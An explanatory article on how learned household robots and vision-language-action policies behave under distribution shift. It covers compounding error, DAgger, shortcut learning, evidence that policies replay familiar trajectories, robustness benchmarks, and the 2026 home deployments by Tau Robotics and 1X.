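# Robots that learn in the open world, and how unfamiliar experience changes their behaviour

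## Learned robots, training data and unfamiliar conditions

A learned robot's movements come from a neural network that engineers have trained on examples or by trial and error. Older factory robots repeat a programmed path, so every part must be exactly where that path leads. A learned robot can pick up a cup even when its position varies slightly. In 2026 a few companies have begun to send such robots into private homes, where the position of nearly every object varies. Homes differ from the training conditions, and recordings from some of these homes are used for further training. Unfamiliar conditions and further training can both change what a robot does, but through different mechanisms.

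A robot's policy is the trained function that turns what the robot senses and the instruction it receives into movements. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve after deployment, reports that most policies for humanoid robots stay frozen once the robot is in use. Meanwhile, the rooms, tasks, users and the robot's own body keep changing.

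An imaginary kitchen robot has two arms on a wheeled base. Engineers trained it in a laboratory kitchen to empty a dishwasher, and it is now in the home of a family with a toddler.

### Training a policy

The simplest way to train the kitchen robot is behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns to copy recorded demonstrations. A person steers the arms by remote control through the job several hundred times. At each instant a computer stores the sensor readings *o*, the written instruction *l* and the command *a* that the person gave. Five hundred demonstrations of thirty seconds each, at ten commands a second, give 150,000 such records. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ, the very many numbers that fix what it computes, until the average error over all *N* records is small:

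L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ, lᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

Here π_θ(oᵢ, lᵢ) is the command that the policy produces for the *i*-th record, and aᵢ is the command that the person gave. Squared distance is the textbook measure of error, but many current systems use others. The formula measures only how closely the policy's commands match the person's in the recorded situations, not whether the glass reached the shelf unbroken.

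Reinforcement learning trains a robot with rewards instead of demonstrations. The robot receives a reward *r* at each step, say 1 when a glass stands in the cupboard and minus 5 when one breaks. Training adjusts the policy's weights θ so that actions which led to more reward than usual become more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount γ, a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The data come from the policy's own attempts, and a bad policy would break many glasses, so engineers do much of this training in simulation. 1X (2026), the American company that makes the home robot NEO, lists simulated reinforcement learning among its methods.

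A robot trained in simulation can perform a routine superbly and then crash when it encounters a kerb, a wall or a small child that the simulation did not include. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes this drawback of simulation using the phrase "blind gymnast", from Jim Fan of the chip company Nvidia.

Developers often use both methods in turn. Alexander Koch, chief executive of the San Francisco company Tau Robotics, told CBS News (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*) that the company's cleaning robots will first learn to imitate human performance and then train to exceed it. He did not name the method for the second step, but reinforcement learning is the usual candidate, since copying alone gives no reason to expect a robot to outperform the person it copies. The monograph *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory,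 lists the stages of training large robot models in a similar order: general pretraining, supervised training for particular work, reinforcement learning, and then continual learning from deployment.

Those large models are mostly vision-language-action models, or VLAs. To make a VLA, developers take a network already trained on images and text and train it further to produce robot actions. Its input is one or more camera images and a written instruction such as "put the glasses in the cupboard", usually with the current positions of the joints. Its output is a short series of motor targets, such as how far to move each hand and how wide to open each gripper. Some VLAs generate these numbers one after another, much as a language model generates words, while others start from random numbers and refine them into a smooth movement. Either way, the robot carries out the movement, takes new images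 and runs the network again. Pretraining can teach a VLA to connect the word "colander" with how a colander looks, even if no robot demonstration included one, but the VLA has to learn how hard to grip it from the robot data.

### The training distribution and four ways to leave it

The training distribution is the range of situations in the data together with how often each occurs. Frequency matters because rare situations contribute very little to the average error. If three of the kitchen robot's 500 demonstrations involved a wet glass, training could make that error small even though the robot still handled wet glasses badly. A situation that is absent from the training data, or very rare in it, is out of distribution (OOD). Distribution shift is the wider term for any difference between the situations a robot meets in use and those in its training data.

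There is no sharp boundary between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. No two camera images from a real kitchen are identical, and the purpose of training is to produce sensible commands for inputs that differ a little from the recorded ones. A home already recorded adds less to the training distribution than a new one, and one company's prices reflect this. Hindustan Times reports that a cleaning firm run by the robotics startup Asimov gives customers their first three-hour clean free in exchange for sensor recordings, then charges from $10 an hour for later visits.

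Nguyen and colleagues attribute distribution shift to new environments, new tasks, new users and changes in the robot's body. For household robots, it helps to split "environment" into how things look and how they behave, and to group changes in the robot's body with how things behave.

A shift in appearance changes the robot's camera images but not its job or the forces involved. The laboratory had white counters under ceiling lights, while the family has a patterned counter, and low evening sun casts the window frame's shadow across it. The glasses weigh the same, but the images are unlike any in the training data.

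The physics of a task can change while the camera images stay the same. The family owns a stoneware bowl that looks like the laboratory's plastic one but weighs four times as much, so the usual lift barely raises it. The robot's own body changes too. After a year, the rubber on its fingertips has worn smooth, and a glass slips under the same command that once held it. Cables inside robot arms also break after enough bending, so the American robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times. Nguyen and colleagues add sensor drift, a gradual error in sensor readings. Wear is perhaps the easiest of these changes to overlook, because nobody has moved anything.

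A new task is a request that the demonstrations did not cover. The request "Leave the baby's bottles on the rack to dry" involves familiar objects and a familiar room, but it is new because every laboratory demonstration ended with the dishwasher empty and the cupboard full.

New people should be treated as a separate kind of unfamiliar condition because they change several things at once. A robot may have been trained in a laboratory around technicians who stood behind a line on the floor and gave instructions in full sentences. In a home, a toddler may reach into the open dishwasher while the robot's arm is moving, then move again in response to the arm.

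### Three routes from experience to changed behaviour

Suppose after three weeks in the home, the kitchen robot begins to leave glasses on the counter below the cupboard. The family notices this odd habit, which could have at least three different causes.

The family may have hung a new lamp, whose reflection in the cupboard door resembles the edge of a shelf. The policy is fixed, so its weights have not changed since the robot left the laboratory, but it produces a bad command when it receives the unfamiliar image. The robot has learned nothing, even though its new behaviour looks like a learned habit. If the family removes the lamp, the old behaviour returns.

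The robot can instead keep an experience memory, a store of records or lessons from earlier tasks that software adds to the model's input. When the father took a glass out of the cupboard and set it on the counter, the software stored a note, "user prefers glasses on counter", which it now adds to every instruction about glasses. The model's weights are the same as when it left the laboratory, so deleting the note would undo the change in behaviour. NEO already offers a simple form of this memory and can remember where its owner left the keys, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*.

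The last possibility is that the manufacturer trained the network on recordings it had collected from many homes, including some where people left glasses on the counter, and sent the new weights to the robot overnight. In that case the change has nothing to do with the lamp or the memory, and only reloading the old weights would restore the old behaviour.

The original policy computed a = π_θ(o, l). With the lamp, it computes π_θ(o′, l), where only the observation differs. With the note, it computes π_θ(o, l, m), where *m* is the memory. After retraining, it computes π_θ′(o, l), with new weights θ′. Someone watching the arm sees only *a*, so to tell these cases apart, an investigator needs a record of which weights were running and what the memory held, or has to restore the old conditions one at a time. The worn fingertips complicate this further because the command is the same as before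 and only its result has changed.

Nguyen and colleagues make the corresponding distinction by timescale. In a fast loop, of milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts without changing its policy or memory. In a slow loop, of hours to months, accumulated experience updates them. They reserve the term "self-evolution" for lasting changes that come from the robot's own experience or from human feedback, and that the robot has some mechanism for initiating itself. Post-deployment learning is a broader term for any lasting change to a policy or memory made from experience gathered in use, whoever initiates it. The broader definition matters in practice because, in homes in 2026, the companies mostly initiate these changes.

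### Who is putting learned robots into homes

Homes are still a small part of the business. CBS News cites a Barclays estimate that 15,000 humanoid robots were deployed in 2025, 90 per cent of them in industrial settings. The best-documented household case is the cleaning service that Tau Robotics opened in San Francisco in late July 2026, at $30 an hour, as a pilot for up to 1,000 invited households. Koch told KTVU in August that the company had eight humanoids, most of them busy with development (*Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*). By early December Tau was usually sending two robots to a visit and had added Los Angeles to its service area, according to Maxam (2026), *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*. That short article was researched with AI and relies on a local television report and Tau's website.

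A trained operator elsewhere watches the live camera feed throughout the visit and decides when to let the robot do a task alone and when to steer it. Koch told CBS News that the robot does not know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that people mostly direct such things. Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek article based on Reuters, lists stairs among the surfaces on which the robot can move. Both may be true if an operator steers the robot on stairs. Because an operator can step in at any time, a clean kitchen is weak evidence of what the policy can do alone. Neither CBS News nor KTVU reports how much of a visit the robot completes unaided.

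Tau uses the recordings for training, and recording is compulsory. The company's website, as quoted by KTVU, describes the video as "not a byproduct of the cleaning. It is the training data." Tau also logs depth measurements, the robot's internal readings and every motion command from the operator, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*. Behaviour cloning requires sensor readings paired with human commands, so each visit also produces demonstrations for training. Koch hopes to phase out the operators around 2028 or 2029.

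NEO's customers have mostly been waiting for their robots. 1X announced in April 2026 that its Californian factory had begun full-scale production, that the first robots were going to its own laboratory and to internal home testing, and that customer shipments would follow within the year. In November, SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reported that staff had received the early units for their homes and that some American customers were due to get theirs before the end of the year. It also reported that the 10,000 robots 1X describes as sold were reservations with a refundable $200 deposit.

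NEO is designed to do basic chores alone. For anything harder, the owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot using a virtual-reality headset. These sessions also train the underlying model, though owners may refuse to let 1X use their data for improvement. It is hard to judge how much NEO can do alone in an unfamiliar home before customers have it. SlashGear reports that it completed no task without a human operator when the *Wall Street Journal* tested it in October 2025, but that was more than a year ago and 1X has introduced new models since.

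The company Gatsby says it completed a fully autonomous clean with a humanoid robot in San Francisco in May, and X Square Robot's machines reportedly work beside human cleaners in Chinese homes (The Gadgeteer, 2026). Market Business News reports that Figure, another Californian maker, has tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes.

### Degrees of exposure

All of these robots have restricted exposure to the world. How open that exposure is depends on who chooses where each robot operates, which tasks it does, which data to keep and when each update happens.

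The Chinese company AgiBot's "data factory" is at the closed end of the range. Hindustan Times describes it as 3,000 square metres of purpose-built rooms, including an entire mock convenience store, where people steer robots through set tasks. AgiBot chooses everything there, while Tau has less control. Tau picks households from a waiting list, but it cannot arrange their furniture, and customers can put any room or object off limits. Bedrooms and bathrooms are excluded unless the customer opts in. NEO's owner can also mark areas that the robot may not enter. These limits protect privacy, but they also shape the training distribution of the next policy, since a robot that never enters bedrooms collects no data about them. The sample is also skewed towards people who do not mind cameras in the house.

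The choice of tasks is similarly divided. A Tau customer books the cleaning, but the operator decides from minute to minute what the robot attempts alone. NEO's owner sets the chores, although 1X will block cooking at first. If operators take over mainly at difficult moments, the records of those moments will consist of human commands and contain little evidence of what the policy would have done by itself.

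The two companies differ most in how much control they give people over their data. NEO's owner can withhold it. Tau's customer can only ask for deletion after the visit; otherwise the company keeps the footage indefinitely. If the footage has already been used in training, Tau will not use it again, but the company says it cannot "un-train" a finished model. In the kitchen robot example, the family could have the note about glasses erased, but a new set of weights trained on their evenings would still be influenced by them.

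In both cases, the manufacturer decides when to update the robot. KTVU reports that Tau describes training as an ongoing process but gives no dates for new versions, and SMARTmania gives no schedule for NEO either. A household could therefore live with a fixed policy for months while its recordings accumulate elsewhere, then find that the robot behaves differently although nothing in the house has changed.

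## Why a fixed policy fails when conditions change

The kitchen robot runs on a fixed policy until its next update. A low training error does not mean that it will cope until then. Small mistakes can lead it into situations that no demonstration covered. It may also have learned to respond to a cue that happened to accompany the right action in the laboratory but does not in the family's home.

### How small errors compound

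Suppose the robot is carrying a glass to the cupboard. In every demonstration, the hand reached the shelf slightly above its edge because the person steering it was careful. This time the policy's commands are slightly wrong, and the glass arrives 2 centimetres too low. No recording contains that view, so the policy was never trained to respond to it. A second mistake is therefore more likely than the first was, and it may push the glass lower still, where the camera image resembles the recordings even less.

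In what engineers call compounding error, a robot's own movements take it outside the training distribution, even if its surroundings stay the same. A program that sorts photographs does not have this problem, because mislabelling one photograph has no effect on the next. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) start from the fact that a policy's output changes its later inputs, whereas standard learning theory assumes that examples arrive independently from one distribution.

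Let ε be the chance of a wrong action at each step while the robot is in states that the demonstrator visited, and let T be the number of steps. Take ε = 0.01 and T = 100, which is ten seconds at ten commands a second, and treat the errors as independent. The chance of finishing without any error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37 per cent. A robot that recovers from each error at once spends εT = 1 step in error on average. A robot that never recovers is in error at step t if it went wrong at that step or any earlier one, which has probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding these probabilities over the hundred steps gives its average time in error:

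Σₜ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 37 steps

The two 37s agree only because εT equals 1 here. A lower error rate makes the effect of task length easier to see. At ε = 0.001, the robot that never recovers spends about 4.9 steps in error over a task of 100 steps and 18.8 over a task of 200. Doubling the task length nearly quadruples the time in error, so that time grows roughly with T².

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general bound of this form in 2010, which Ross and colleagues restate:

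J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

J(π) is the total cost of the policy's run, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and J(π*) is the demonstrator's. The bound gives only an upper limit on the extra cost. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, that limit is 100, which rules out nothing because 100 steps can't cost more than 100 anyway. The bound still has the right order of growth for the worst case, since the extra cost does rise with T² on some tasks. In household jobs, the robot can recover from some errors but not others. A hand that starts slightly off course may drift back, but a robot that has dropped a glass cannot return to the demonstrated states.

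The calculation also assumes a familiar kitchen. Unfamiliar conditions raise ε from the first step, before any errors compound. If low evening sun raised the error rate from 0.001 to 0.01, the robot that never recovers would spend about 37 steps in error over the same ten seconds, instead of about 5.

### Corrections in the states the robot reaches

More demonstrations of the same careful kind do little about this, since they show the same states again. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method that collects different data. A first policy trains on ordinary demonstrations and then controls the robot. For every state the robot reaches, the expert supplies the command that would have been right there. The method adds these pairs of states and commands to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle. After some rounds, the data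 include the state in which the robot holds the glass 2 centimetres too low, and the command that lifts it.

The corresponding bound is J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the states that the policy itself visits, which is not the same as the ε in the earlier bound. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only as εT. If the wrong action breaks the glass, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic growth returns. The guarantee for DAgger adds a constant to this bound and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT and a policy that can fit all the collected data well.

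Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in video games, not on physical robots. In a kart-racing game, a simple controller learned to copy a person's steering from a shrunken image of the screen. Adding more of the person's laps did not reduce the number of times the kart fell off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The controller trained only on the expert's demonstrations often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert never got into. DAgger's later rounds included that position and the way out of it.

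A physical robot has to make its mistakes before anyone can label them, and in a kitchen those mistakes break glasses. When one of Tau's operators takes over from a struggling robot, the recording also pairs a state the policy reached with a human command.

### Errors in continuous movements

The bounds above count each action as right or wrong. That suits the buttons of a game controller, but a robot's command is a set of continuous numbers, which a policy practically never reproduces exactly. The policy therefore counts as wrong at every step, so ε is 1 and the bound is uninformative. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) instead measures error as distance from the right command, and finds that it can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even under conditions that look harmless.

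The conditions matter for reading the result. The learner has only the expert's recordings, does not know the physics and cannot try anything out. The physical system is stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The expert's commands vary smoothly with the state and contain no randomness. The learned policy is also simple: it looks only at the current state, its average command varies smoothly, and any random variation is the same everywhere. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such problems in which, whatever the training algorithm, at least one member gives an execution error of at least

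C · min{1.05ᴴ · εₙ, c}

where H is the number of steps, εₙ is the order of error that *n* demonstrations allow on the expert's own states, and C and c do not depend on H. Over 100 steps the factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130. Over 300 steps, the length of one of the kitchen robot's demonstrations, it is about 2.3 million, so the cap c is soon what limits the guaranteed error.

A one-dimensional version shows why. Let *x* be the robot's deviation from the demonstrated path, and suppose xₜ₊₁ = ξρxₜ + uₜ, where ρ is slightly above 1 and ξ is either +1 or −1. The demonstrations stay on the path, so the robot cannot learn the sign of ξ from them. A smooth policy responds to a small deviation with roughly u = kx, which multiplies the deviation at each step by k + ρ or k − ρ. For any k, one of these factors has a size of at least ρ, so the deviation grows in that case. This is like backing up a trailer without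 knowing which way it swings, when the correction that straightens it in one case folds it up in the other. This toy system is unstable by itself, but the full proof uses two-dimensional systems that would settle down if left alone and that the policy's corrections destabilise.

In simulations of such a system, an ordinary cloned policy performed worse as training went on, even though its error on held-out recordings fell. Random commands did better in the long run than any of the learned policies, because they left the system free to settle. These are deliberately hard cases, so the growth rate of 1.05 should not be applied to everyday tasks such as unloading a dishwasher. But they show that a small copying error does not guarantee a small error in use. For systems that are unstable by themselves, such as a humanoid balancing on two legs, the corresponding factor is 2ᴴ, and no policy learned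 only from expert recordings avoids it in the worst case.

Two common practices change the conditions of the theorem. The first is action chunking, in which the robot carries out a series of commands before looking again, as many VLAs do. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks keep the execution error within a constant multiple of the copying error, however long the task, provided that the system is stable without feedback. During a chunk, the policy does not react to its own deviation and so cannot amplify it, while the stable system shrinks it. Predicting a chunk but executing only its first command does not have this effect. Robot arms usually meet the stability condition when the policy outputs target positions and a fast conventional controller moves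 the hand to them.

Chunking delays the robot's response to changes in the family's kitchen. If a toddler reaches into the dishwasher during a chunk, the policy can't adjust its commands until the next image. Zhang and colleagues find that the required chunks are short and that longer ones bring little further benefit, so the delay can be kept short but not eliminated.

The second practice is to broaden the data by adding small random disturbances to the robot's movements while a person steers, but recording the commands the person intended. The recordings then cover states near the path and show how to return from each. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the expert's states are spread widely enough, plain behaviour cloning multiplies the copying error by a factor that grows only linearly with the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues add that some recordings should stay undisturbed,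 because training only on disturbed ones shifts the learned path. Their analysis assumes smooth physics and an expert who recovers from small disturbances. Under these assumptions, one round of data collection is enough, whereas DAgger uses repeated rounds. On a simulated running robot, training with strong enough noise performed about as well as the repeated methods.

### Learning from the wrong cue

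These remedies keep the robot near the demonstrated path, but they help less when the policy has learned to rely on the wrong cues to follow it.

Any rule that reproduces the recorded commands has a low training error, even if it is unrelated to the person's reasons for giving them. In causal confusion, a policy treats a consequence or companion of an action as its cause. For example, the kitchen robot's gripper might have a small light that comes on once the fingers have closed. In the recordings, the fingers stay closed while the light is on and open while it is off. The rule "close if the light is on" is wrong only when the person begins to grip a glass or lets go, perhaps two of the 300 records in a demonstration. Its error rate is below 1 per cent, but a robot that follows it never picks up a glass, because the light comes on only after the fingers close. Another thousand demonstrations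 would contain the same pattern. DAgger could help because the robot would hover over a glass with its light off, and the expert would supply the command to close.

Shortcut learning is the wider term for relying on any cue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. In the laboratory, the cupboard always stood to the right of the dishwasher, so "turn right with the glass" fits the demonstrations as well as "find the cupboard and go there". The training error is the same for both rules, but a robot that learned the first would carry the glass to a wall in a kitchen with the cupboard on the left. That robot fails to put the glass away, whereas some other shortcuts lead a robot to pursue a wrong goal competently.

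### Replaying familiar movements

Several recent studies suggest that robot policies often take a shortcut, using the input to select a movement from training and then repeating it. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025), by He, Liu and colleagues, proposes this for diffusion policies, which, like some VLAs, produce a movement by refining random numbers. Under this hypothesis, the network in effect finds the training image most similar to the current one and recalls the movement that went with it. When given pictures of cats and dogs, the policy still produced a movement from its training data. He, Liu and colleagues consider this recall useful because it lets a robot react well after few demonstrations.

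The most detailed evidence on VLAs comes from *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues examined Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7 after further training on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm follows written instructions to move household objects, with 50 demonstrations per task. They distinguished changes that leave the old movement correct, such as a reworded instruction, from changes that require a different movement, such as two objects trading places. Both policies did much worse when a different movement was required.

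To find out what the robot did instead, the researchers ran 381 targeted tests of π0.5 and compared each rollout with the demonstrated tasks. In 69 per cent, the robot followed a familiar behaviour: the original task, another demonstrated task or a mixture. In 27 per cent it did what the changed situation required, or nearly so, and in 4 per cent its movement became incoherent. People assigned these labels, and a second person who labelled 117 of the rollouts agreed fairly well on which ones showed familiar behaviour (κ = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). If anything, the 69 per cent figure understates the failure, because the familiar movement could still succeed in some tests. When those tests were excluded, the robot followed familiar behaviour in 87 per cent of the remaining 291. GR00T-N1.7 did so in 73 per cent of the same 381 tests.

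When Chen and colleagues moved a target object by 10 centimetres, π0.5 generally followed it, so it was not blindly replaying a motion. When they swapped two objects, it often went to the place where the requested object used to be. In nine tests they combined the swap with a shift. Each time, the camera guided the hand accurately to the shifted object now in the requested object's old place, although the instruction named the other one.

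They then changed what the movement-producing part of π0.5 reads, which is an internal summary of the images and the instruction. At every step, they replaced this summary with one computed from the first image and the instruction of a different task. The hand ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. With GR00T-N1.7, this happened in 121 of 200. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the summary changed where the arm went. But the replacement also removed the live view of the scene, and neither policy ever completed the other task. The experiment therefore shows where in the network the direction is chosen, but gives less evidence about how the network stores whole movements.

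Chen and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the demonstrations. In LIBERO, each instruction goes with a narrow range of movements, so a policy can fit the data by using the instruction as a label for the movement. Success remained at least 34 points lower when the required action changed, even as the training data increased from 25 to 100 per cent of the original demonstrations. To address this, they pair demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in visibly different scenes, and train on both members of a pair in the same update.

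In a test on a physical robot arm, a UR5e, each policy learned from 400 demonstrations. A policy trained on repetitions in one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with objects at unseen positions. Spreading the 400 demonstrations over four layouts raised this to 30 of 40, and training on pairs raised it to 35 of 40. Success in familiar positions fell from 40 to 37 of 40. The experiment was small, with one arm and 40 attempts per condition, but the rise from 3 to 35 successes is too large to attribute to chance.

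In simulation, the improvement was limited to instructions that named a new destination. Given such an instruction, π0.5 carried the bowl to the old destination in 29 of 30 rollouts before the new training and in 3 of 30 after it. When the instruction named a different object, the policy still picked up the bowl after the training. Every instruction in that group of tasks had been about a bowl, so the policy could fit the new data without using the object's name.

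### What success by lookup proves

*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026), from the Stuttgart company Sereact, tests how far replaying training data alone can get on the LIBERO benchmark. Its controller uses k nearest neighbours (kNN) in place of a trained policy. It stores every other frame of 1,693 demonstrations, about 137,000 entries, each with the series of commands that followed it. To act, the controller compares the current situation with every entry, using the instruction, the arm's position, the time elapsed, recent history and image features from a network trained on ordinary photographs. It then combines the commands from the 13 closest entries, at most one per demonstration, with weights proportional to e^(−d/τ), where *d* is the distance from the current situation and τ sets how fast the weight falls with distance.

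This lookup succeeded in 91.7 per cent of 2,000 rollouts, against 97.7 per cent for π0.5, the best of the nine VLAs they tested. It beat three of the nine, though two of those scored below their published results in this evaluation. It also lost fewer points than any VLA on LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes appearance, viewpoint and wording. The results differ sharply between the four groups of tasks:

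| Success on LIBERO (%) | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 96.2 | 97.7 |
| Lookup | 88.0 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 81.4 | 91.7 |
| Lookup, instruction ignored | 77.6 | 99.6 | 8.8 | 72.4 | 64.6 |

The bottom row shows that the controller hardly needed the instruction in the Object tasks, because the scene already identified the task. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, and without the instruction the controller succeeded about as often as it would by guessing among the ten. A policy could therefore score well on both groups while ignoring language in the Object tasks and treating each instruction as a fixed label in the Goal tasks.

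A lookup that can only recombine stored movements scores 91.7 per cent on LIBERO, so a score that high is no evidence that a policy can do more. This is a limitation of the benchmark and does not show that VLAs cannot generalise. A policy that understood the task and one that retrieved the nearest recording could both pass, so the score alone cannot establish which method a particular VLA uses.

Grachev and colleagues offer some evidence about the VLAs themselves. They compared the commands of eight VLAs with the predictions of a simpler lookup, which uses only images to find the eight closest frames in recordings of the same task, then takes a weighted average of the commands that followed. For five of the VLAs, the commands were closer to the lookup's predictions than were the commands in demonstrations kept out of its memory. Replay would produce this result, but roughly the same should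 be expected of any competent policy in a familiar scene. A network that has averaged over many people's movements will be smoother than any one person, and so will a weighted average of eight recordings. π0.5's lead doesn't settle whether the VLAs replay or generalise either. The lead is largest on the Long tasks, at almost 15 points. Generalisation might help there, but a somewhat more accurate lookup would also have more steps in which to benefit from its accuracy.

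Tests in which the old movement is wrong are more informative. In those run by Chen and colleagues, the policies mostly fell back on familiar behaviour, though 27 per cent of the π0.5 rollouts met the changed requirement or came close. On the physical arm, a different choice of 400 demonstrations turned failure at unseen positions into success. Narrow demonstrations probably did not force these networks to connect the instruction with the scene, and the networks mostly failed to do so. How far the better-trained policies generalise is still uncertain, because an unseen position may lie between positions they have seen. Running a lookup controller on the same arm with the same 400 demonstrations would help show whether the policies generalise or reuse nearby demonstrations. Grachev and colleagues recommend such baselines for benchmarks and warn that LIBERO's dense demonstrations favour retrieval.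 Their own controller fell to 77.4 per cent with only a tenth of the demonstrations in memory.

Recordings from many homes could supply some of what LIBERO lacks. "Put the glasses away" requires a different movement in almost every kitchen, so a robot cannot choose the right one from the instruction alone. But the difference has to be visible in the camera image. When Chen and colleagues first tried to make paired scenes, they mirrored a table from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94 to 24 per cent.

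## How much performance falls in tests, homes and streets

Researchers need a fixed policy's success rate before and after a known change to measure how much performance it loses in unfamiliar conditions. LIBERO's standard test measures only the rate before the change, because it repeats the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. Newer simulated benchmarks measure the rate after the change. Physical trials are closer to the conditions in a family's kitchen, but few of them repeat the same task in familiar surroundings, and records from robots in service rarely allow a before-and-after comparison.

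### Seven changes to a simulated table

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed LIBERO's tasks in seven ways. It moved the main camera, started the robot's arm in a different position, reworded the instruction, altered the light, replaced the textures of the room and table, added blur and other noise to the images, and rearranged the objects. The changes range from slight, such as turning the camera by 2 degrees, to drastic, such as swinging it up to 75 degrees around the scene. The benchmark has 10,030 tasks.

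OpenVLA, an open VLA from 2024, succeeds in 76.5 per cent of rollouts on the original LIBERO tasks. On LIBERO-Plus it averages 15.6 per cent, and only 0.8 per cent when the camera changes. Its successor, OpenVLA-OFT, averages 69.6 per cent. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites a later figure of 85.7 per cent for π0.5. The paper's own rollouts average about 85 per cent if every task counts equally. The last column below pools these rollouts by type of change.

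| Success on LIBERO-Plus (%) | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8 | 56.4 | 92.8 | 68.8 |
| Arm's starting position | 3.5 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 79.6 |
| Wording | 23.0 | 79.5 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| Light | 8.1 | 88.7 | 94.9 | 96.3 |
| Background | 34.8 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 75.8 | 89.3 | 88.4 |
| Object layout | 28.5 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
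| All tasks | 15.6 | 69.6 | 79.5 | 85.2 |

For the "varied training" column, Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 simulated demonstrations in varied scenes. The model then handled most camera changes, but still failed in about 70 per cent of rollouts that began with the arm in an unusual position.

Some of the progress since OpenVLA comes from a second camera rather than from data. OpenVLA uses only the main camera, while OpenVLA-OFT also has one on the robot's wrist. The benchmark changes the main camera but leaves the wrist camera in place. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded in only 10.4 per cent of rollouts when the main camera was changed. The wrist camera also helps with changes in lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of rollouts.

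A policy that ignores its instruction will do just as well when the instruction is reworded, so a good score on reworded instructions doesn't by itself show that a policy follows them. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks with a blank instruction as with the original one. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero.

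A home usually changes several things at once. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. If each change removes a fixed fraction of successes regardless of the other, then

s₁₁ = s₁₀ · s₀₁ / s₀₀

For camera changes and image noise together, this rule predicts that OpenVLA-OFT will succeed about 44 per cent of the time (0.564 × 0.758 / 0.971). Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 rollouts per pair, and found that success was consistently lower than the rule predicts. A robot in a home with a patterned counter, low evening sun and a slightly bent camera mount is therefore likely to lose more performance than the separate scores suggest.

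### Moved objects and a fault in the test

Most of the changes in LIBERO-Plus leave the robot's task the same. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes more changes that require a different movement. It rewords instructions and alters objects' colour, texture or size, but it also swaps objects' positions and combines familiar parts into new tasks. When objects swapped places, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell to zero. The best result for π0.5 was 38 per cent, on the Goal tasks. In one demonstration, Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing, and the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

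Much of the collapse on the new tasks came from a fault in the benchmark. Each task file contained the new instruction, but the evaluation code took the instruction from the file's name, which had not changed. A policy might therefore receive the old instruction to put the bowl on the cabinet and fail even if it did so, because the simulator checked whether the plate was there.

The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the fault. After correcting it, Chen and colleagues measured between 11 and 53 per cent success for π0.5 on the four groups of new tasks, where the public leaderboard lists 0 or 1 per cent. To check that the new Object tasks were feasible, they ran a simple program that read the instruction and knew the objects' true positions. It succeeded in 90 of 100 rollouts, compared with 11 per cent for π0.5. The fault therefore explains only part of the low scores. It also cannot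 explain the failures with exchanged objects, because that test keeps the original instruction.

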